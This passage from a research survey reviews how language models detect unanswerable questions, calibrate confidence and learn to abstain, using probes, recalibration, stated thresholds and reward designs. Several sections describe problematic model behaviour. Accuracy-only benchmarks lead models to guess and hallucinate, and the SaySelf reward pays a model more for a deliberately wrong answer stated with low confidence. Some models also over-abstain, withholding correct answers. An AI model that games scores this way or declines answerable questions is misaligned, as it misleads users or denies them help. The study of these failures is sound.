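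Calibration can also fail to transfer to new kinds of question. The researchers applied Platt scaling to probes trained on other kinds of question and had the system abstain when the estimated probability that a question was unanswerable exceeded 0.5. For the two models they examined in detail, the system abstained on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The probes still ranked questions better than chance within most data sets. Adding a one-sentence instruction on when to abstain gave better overall results than the probe for all four models tested.

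Probes trained on single questions failed on conversations, where a question can become answerable as the user adds details. The study used 423 constructed conversations in which a user reveals the parts of a maths, programming or writing task one message at a time. At the middle and late layers, where the probes normally work best, the AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of four models. In most conversations, the probes indicated one or two messages too early that the model had enough information.

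Training new probes on the conversations raised the AUROC to about 0.93. But a classifier using only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, and a message's position in the conversation was about as informative as the probe.

The researchers then had each model ask a clarifying question whenever its new probe indicated that information was missing, and a simulated user supplied it. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed correctly.

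| Policy | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Recap all user messages before the final answer | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Ask when the probe detects missing information | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Ask exactly when information is missing | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |

A better probe wouldn't have helped much, because knowing that a detail is missing is useful only if the model can use the answer it gets when it asks. Qwen did worse when it asked at exactly the right times than when it had no special instructions, and for most of the models a simple recap worked at least as well as asking at the right times.

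### Answerability or wording

Wagner found that the wording of SelfAware's questions predicts their labels, and the same is true of RepLiQA, a set of questions about invented documents. Zhang and colleagues predicted RepLiQA's labels from the question alone with a score of 0.982, although the label is supposed to depend on the document. A classifier using only the number of words in the question and passage also had higher average accuracy over the two classes than either model's probe.

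A probe that transfers to other data sets may still rely on shallow features. Slobodkin and colleagues took their probes' transfer as a sign that the probes had found something more abstract than shallow features of one data set. However, in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a word-count classifier trained on SelfAware or KUQ (another set of questions with unknown answers) had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 when tested on the other set. KUQ combines its sources in the same way as SelfAware, so the same clue works in both.

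The best evidence for probes comes from data sets without such clues. One of the maths sets and the MuSiQue set used in the transfer tests contain pairs of examples that differ only in whether information is missing. Classifiers based on word counts had AUROCs of 0.24 and 0.48 on these sets, while probes did far better. On SQuAD 2.0, Zhang and colleagues' text-only classifiers were right 51% to 54% of the time.

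For questions that nobody can answer, the evidence is mixed. After the part of the activations that word counts could predict was removed in the transfer tests, probes could still separate SelfAware's two classes, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92. However, removing that part also improved transfer from SelfAware to maths in every model, to 0.80 in one case, so the earlier failure to transfer may have come from wording. The study does not establish whether models represent unknown answers separately from missing information.

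A probe that does better than word counts might still be detecting only that a name in the question never appears in the passage, rather than that the passage lacks an answer. That cue would work on many of these examples but fail when the passage mentions the name without answering the question.

### Estimating success before answering

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Internal Confidence*, a method that needs no labelled training questions and so can't learn the wording of a particular data set. The prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately, yes or no. The program computes the probability of "yes" from the activations at every layer for the last few tokens, instead of using only the final output. It then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the last layer and token.

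Like P(IK), Internal Confidence estimates whether a question falls within a model's knowledge. All the test questions had known answers, so the results can't show whether it detects false premises.

The method's average AUROC over two sets of factual questions and one of maths problems was 0.598 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.642 for one with 8 billion and 0.671 for one with 14 billion. These scores are modest, but the method is fast because the model doesn't have to write an answer. On the maths problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question with the largest model and reached an AUROC of 0.668. Using the probability of a finished answer gave 0.685 but took 25 seconds, and semantic entropy gave 0.600 in 152 seconds.

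A system could use such a score to decide when to search the web or pass a question to a larger model. If it needs probabilities, it should recalibrate the score first, because the largest model's scores on trivia questions had an expected calibration error of 0.265.

### Why a model may answer despite the signal

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this information affects the first word of a reply. They compared the highest logit among tokens that could begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", with the highest logit among all other tokens:

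margin = highest answering logit − highest abstaining logit

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Across ten open models and three data sets, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that produce the margin. They attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and feed-forward block and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Typically, about 5% of the parts mattered. The parts that push a model toward answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that push it toward abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the later signals are often too weak to reverse the earlier ones.

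The weakness of the later signals does not seem to fully explain why the models favour answering unanswerable questions, because multiplying those signals by as much as 1,000 hardly changed how often the models did so. A tenfold increase in the parts that favour answering nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

A small network trained on the activations of these parts chose correctly 12.2 percentage points more often than a rule based on the sign of the margin. Some of the gain may come from a better threshold, since zero may not be the best cutoff. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about images, and narrowed it by using the internal signal to make an explicit decision before the model writes its reply.

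A probe is a separate classifier trained on hundreds of labelled examples, and the model may have no mechanism that uses the same information in the same way. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model knows a question is unanswerable and answers anyway. Flan-UL2's F1 on Natural Questions also rose from 13.8 to 83.9 when the prompt mentioned unanswerable questions, so much of its earlier failure came from a prompt that didn't give it the option to decline.

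### Using ambiguity to improve confidence

Internal directions can also guide training. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) uses pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other rewritten to have a single meaning. For each of four types of ambiguity, it averages the differences between the activations of the two sentences.

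Adding these directions to a model's activations made it slightly more likely to label a sentence ambiguous, especially for sentences that were ambiguous. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B began to treat the identity of "the current Dalai Lama" as unclear. However, adding the directions only sometimes improved calibration.

The researchers then developed a training method called DART, which penalises changes to the activations at one layer unless they lie along the ambiguity directions. The loss for one training question is

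loss = (1 − λ) × log loss + λ × (size of the change outside the ambiguity directions)²

where λ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty gets most of the weight. If the probability is 0.1, learning the right answer matters more.

Nikas and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of open-ended questions that often have more than one interpretation. They measured calibration with SmoothECE and answer quality by word overlap with the reference answers.

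| Method | Calibration error | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Adding ambiguity directions, no training | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Using the ambiguity directions reduced the remaining calibration error from 0.127 to 0.090, but the answers were slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. A measure of how useful the confidence scores were for decisions rose only from 0.777 to 0.778.

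DART still produces one confidence score per answer, so a system can't use it to decide whether to ask what the user meant. Platt scaling and similar maps also reduced calibration error substantially on multiple-choice questions without fine-tuning, and Nikas and colleagues often got further improvements by combining these maps with DART.

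## Training and scoring models to say they do not know

Probes and recalibration maps work on a finished model. Developers can also train the model to decline questions or state its confidence more accurately. The result depends on which behaviour the training rewards, and the usual tests of language models reward guessing.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to make things up. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine give no credit for "I don't know".

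Developers use such scores to choose between models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong, but it still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

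Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a threshold stated in the prompt. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is above t, as under Chow's rule. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula. The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent rule that awards t points for abstaining and doesn't penalize errors.

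The new part is telling the model the threshold, so that the same model can guess in a quiz and abstain when errors would be harmful.

If a question has no right answer, p is zero for every answer. A test that scores only accuracy gives 0 points whether the model invents an answer or declines. The penalty for wrong answers makes declining better at any t above zero, but the model still has to detect that p is zero.

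### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models it tested abstained more as the threshold t rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four would have scored better by declining every question.

Moon tested open models in more detail. The main test put trivia questions with known answers to 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved after different stages of post-training. The prompt told the model that abstaining would earn t points and that it should abstain if its chance of being right was below t. Some prompts added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions.

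| Model | Rule only: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 | With the added line: t = 0.5 / 0.75 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8% / 4% / 3% | 82% / 76% / 78% |
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

The added line affected abstention far more than the threshold, which had almost no effect. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points without the line and by 0.8 with it, although a higher threshold should increase abstention.

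A model with a constant rate above 90% could in principle be following its instructions, if it rated nearly all its answers below 50%. But those ratings would be much too low. After recalibration, P(True) scores were above 0.5 for 46% of the questions on average, and the answers to those questions were right 71% of the time.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with the rule. Without the added line, one version declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on 40% of the questions, which no fixed estimate of p could justify. Moon also told the model how likely a candidate answer was to be right, for example 70%, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31, but barely used the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

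### Fine-tuning on refusals

An early training method, R-Tuning (2023), teaches a model to express doubt about questions it tends to get wrong:

1. The engineer asks the model many questions with known answers.
2. A program compares each reply with the reference answer.
3. The program adds "I am sure" to the training examples that the model got right and "I am unsure" to those it got wrong.
4. The engineer fine-tunes the model on these examples.

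The training signal is whether the model's answer is correct. An engineer could label unanswerable questions "unsure", but the model would learn to respond to them in the same way as to questions it merely gets wrong. *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that two labels are coarse.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B in a similar way, but made the label depend on the threshold in the prompt, which was either 0.5 or 0.9. The model learned to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) was above that threshold. It answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that was not in the training data. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly restored the expected pattern of more answers at lower thresholds, but the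 added sentence still undid the abstention.

### Reinforcement learning with a stated threshold

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. But a fixed reward suits only one threshold, and an earlier attempt to train one model for all thresholds failed.

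*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm samples several replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of ten replies are right and four are wrong, a penalty of 1 per error gives each right reply a training weight of 0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. A penalty of 9 gives the same weights, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Unless a group also contains abstentions, the model can't learn from it that a higher threshold means a larger penalty for errors.

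They removed the division and shrank all rewards at high thresholds so that the large penalties would not dominate training. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained more often, going from about 19% to 49% averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%.

The model therefore responds to the threshold, though 81% is still below 90%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold, compared with 39 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model whose answers were right only 8% of the time at every threshold would do about as badly. Training on correctness didn't teach the model to recognise which obscure facts it knew.

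### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state a confidence percentage and to reward it for accuracy. Rewarding right answers alone tends to worsen calibration, and it reduced abstention in the Tülu 3 models, so some developers add a proper scoring rule to the reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c for the stated confidence, Yang and colleagues compared two such rewards:

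- SaySelf: 1 − 2(y − c)²
- RLCR: y − (y − c)²

Both rewards are highest on average when c equals the true probability p, but they favour different answers. When c = p, the average reward is 1 − 2p(1 − p) under SaySelf and p² under RLCR, which gives 0.52 and 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1, the lowest allowed, gets 0.98 under SaySelf and −0.01 under RLCR. Under SaySelf, a model can therefore get a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence than for its best answer.

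Yang and colleagues' method, C3RL, rewards right answers and adds two terms to the reward. The first adds 0.1 points if the confidence is above the midpoint for a right answer or below it for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. This isn't a proper scoring rule, since it treats confidences of 6 and 10 out of 10 alike. The second adds 0.5 points for solving a question that the original model always got wrong, and subtracts 0.5 for failing one that the original model always got right.

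The first two columns of results below are averages over three sets of text questions for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The other two come from ALCUNA, a test with 158 questions about invented entities and 88 answerable ones. A confidence of 5 or less out of 10 counted as abstention.

| Training | Accuracy, text questions | ECE, text questions | Abstention, invented entities | ECE, answerable ALCUNA questions |
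|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 0.337 | 24.7% | 0.014 |
| Right answers only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 23.4% | 0.034 |
| SaySelf | 56.6% | 0.117 | 96.2% | 0.242 |
| RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 66.5% | 0.015 |
| C3RL | 64.5% | 0.107 | 73.4% | 0.002 |

SaySelf abstained most on invented entities, but its confidence was far too low on the answerable ALCUNA questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell from 97.7% before training to 96.6%, a difference of about one question, although Yang and colleagues call the drop severe. SaySelf lost more accuracy on the other text questions, where it scored 8.7 points below a model trained on right answers only. For Llama 3.2 3B the gap was 25.6 points, as one would expect from a reward that gives credit for bad answers.

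C3RL roughly tripled abstention on invented entities without this loss, although all its training questions had answers. This is encouraging, but the training signal was still correctness, and invented names are unfamiliar to any model. The prompt also included an instruction to state the lowest confidence if more information was needed. Neither the unfamiliar names nor this instruction would help with the question about Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*, because both names are famous and the question seems complete.

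### Varying the evidence

A patient who has been tired for two months may seem to lack iron, until a further blood test reveals coeliac disease. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, train a model's confidence to change with the evidence in this way. Their method, SuffiCE, has three steps:

1. Take a problem and make several versions of it, each with a different selection of the evidence.
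2. Sample several answers to each version and record the share that are right.
3. Show the model each version and ask whether to answer now or seek more information. Train the probability of "answer" to match the recorded share.

A model can be calibrated even if its confidence does not follow the evidence. If it gets one version of a question right 20% of the time and another version right 80% of the time, a constant confidence of 50% is calibrated across both versions equally weighted.

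The method uses the model's success rate as the label, so the training signal combines whether the model answers correctly with whether the supplied text is enough to answer the question. A model that already knows a fact can therefore learn to answer without the paragraph that contains it. Because every problem has an answer, the method doesn't teach a model to spot false presuppositions.

SuffiCE is especially useful for comparison because its experiment included Platt scaling, fitted to the untrained model's scores using the same success rates. MIMIC contains real hospital cases, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MuSiQue contains questions that require several facts.

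| Model and data | Brier score: original / Platt / trained | AUROC: original and Platt / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, MIMIC | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.686 / 0.844 |
| Kimi K2.6, MedQA | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.707 / 0.795 |
| Kimi K2.6, MuSiQue | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 | 0.750 / 0.787 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, MIMIC | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.788 / 0.857 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, MedQA | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.744 / 0.826 |
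| Qwen3.8 27B, MuSiQue | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.738 / 0.830 |

Platt scaling alone achieved more than 80% of the improvement in the Brier score for Kimi, and between a third and two thirds for Qwen. Only training improved the ranking, which Platt scaling left unchanged.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The test topics were different from the training topics. The training target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option.

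They compared the trained confidence with this accuracy and with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. For M options it is

consistency = 1 − H/log M

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of three others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, but its accuracy is only 0.01.

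The models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy before training and 0.73 on the test topics after training. On science and medicine, however, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Qwen3.5 9B's confidence on medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy was often lower.

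Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the arithmetic test questions resembled the training questions. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence again followed consistency more closely. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence also followed accuracy less closely and consistency more closely as a question's text became less similar to the training questions.

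The models learned to track the consistency of their answers early in training, and this ability carried over to other subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and did not do so as well outside the subjects they were trained on. They may have learned how well they do on familiar kinds of question and relied on the consistency of their answers for the rest. However, the evidence that they track accuracy across a whole test set comes from arithmetic, where features such as the size of the numbers may indicate how hard a question is.

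An error that a model makes consistently can therefore escape this training when the topic is new. The models in the study were small and answered without reasoning. All the questions had correct answers, so the study doesn't measure what happens with unanswerable ones. But if a model always answers 1939 when asked what year Orwell published *Tom Sawyer*, which he didn't write, a confidence score based on consistency would be high.

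### The cost of abstaining too often

A model that declines every question makes no errors, so a fall in errors does not by itself show that training or prompting has worked. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let models abstain on questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure facts, then made them guess to see which right answers they had withheld. Both models below were given only an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions. GPT-5 mini answered 29% and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right.

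Their alternative prompt contains a request for a confidence percentage, a list of principles such as truthfulness, and payoffs of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability of being right, answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is above 0.4, or p is above 0.7. The next table, calculated from their results for GPT-5 mini, shows outcomes per 100 questions and total scores under two different error penalties, with 0 points for abstaining.

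| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 45 | 52 | 3 | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 | 16 | 3 |
| Confidence, principles and payoffs | 36 | 20 | 44 | 16 | −24 |

Whether a model abstains too much depends on how heavily errors are penalized, although a better ranking would help at any penalty. Zong and colleagues treat the heavy abstention in the middle row as a failure, but it does as well as their own prompt with a penalty of 1 and much better with a penalty of 3. Only about 64% of the answers their prompt let through were right, which is below the prompt's own threshold.

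### Compared with refitting a score

Refitting a calibration map takes far less data than reinforcement learning. Moon used recalibrated P(True) to decide, outside the model, whether to give each answer. With OLMo 3 and a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than declining every question when the map was fitted on 100 labelled questions, but better when it was fitted on 200. The reinforcement-learning runs used 30,000 questions for stated thresholds and about 106,000 for C3RL. SuffiCE requires several versions of each problem and several graded answers to each version.

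Fitting a recalibration map requires only scores and some labelled answers, so a customer can fit one to the confidence percentages that a closed model states. These training methods change the model's weights, which usually only the developer can do unless the weights are public. Training can also change the model's answers, as SaySelf's loss of accuracy shows, whereas a recalibration map changes only the score given to a finished answer.

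Neither approach transfers reliably. When Moon fitted the map on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, the system answered 29% of PopQA's more obscure questions at a threshold of 0.75 and scored worse than if it had declined them all. Trained confidence can carry over better. C3RL, trained on maths, science and logic, had an ECE of 0.092 on the broader MMLU exam, compared with 0.239 after training on right answers only. But Yax and colleagues' results suggest that consistency may carry over rather than knowledge of which answers are right.
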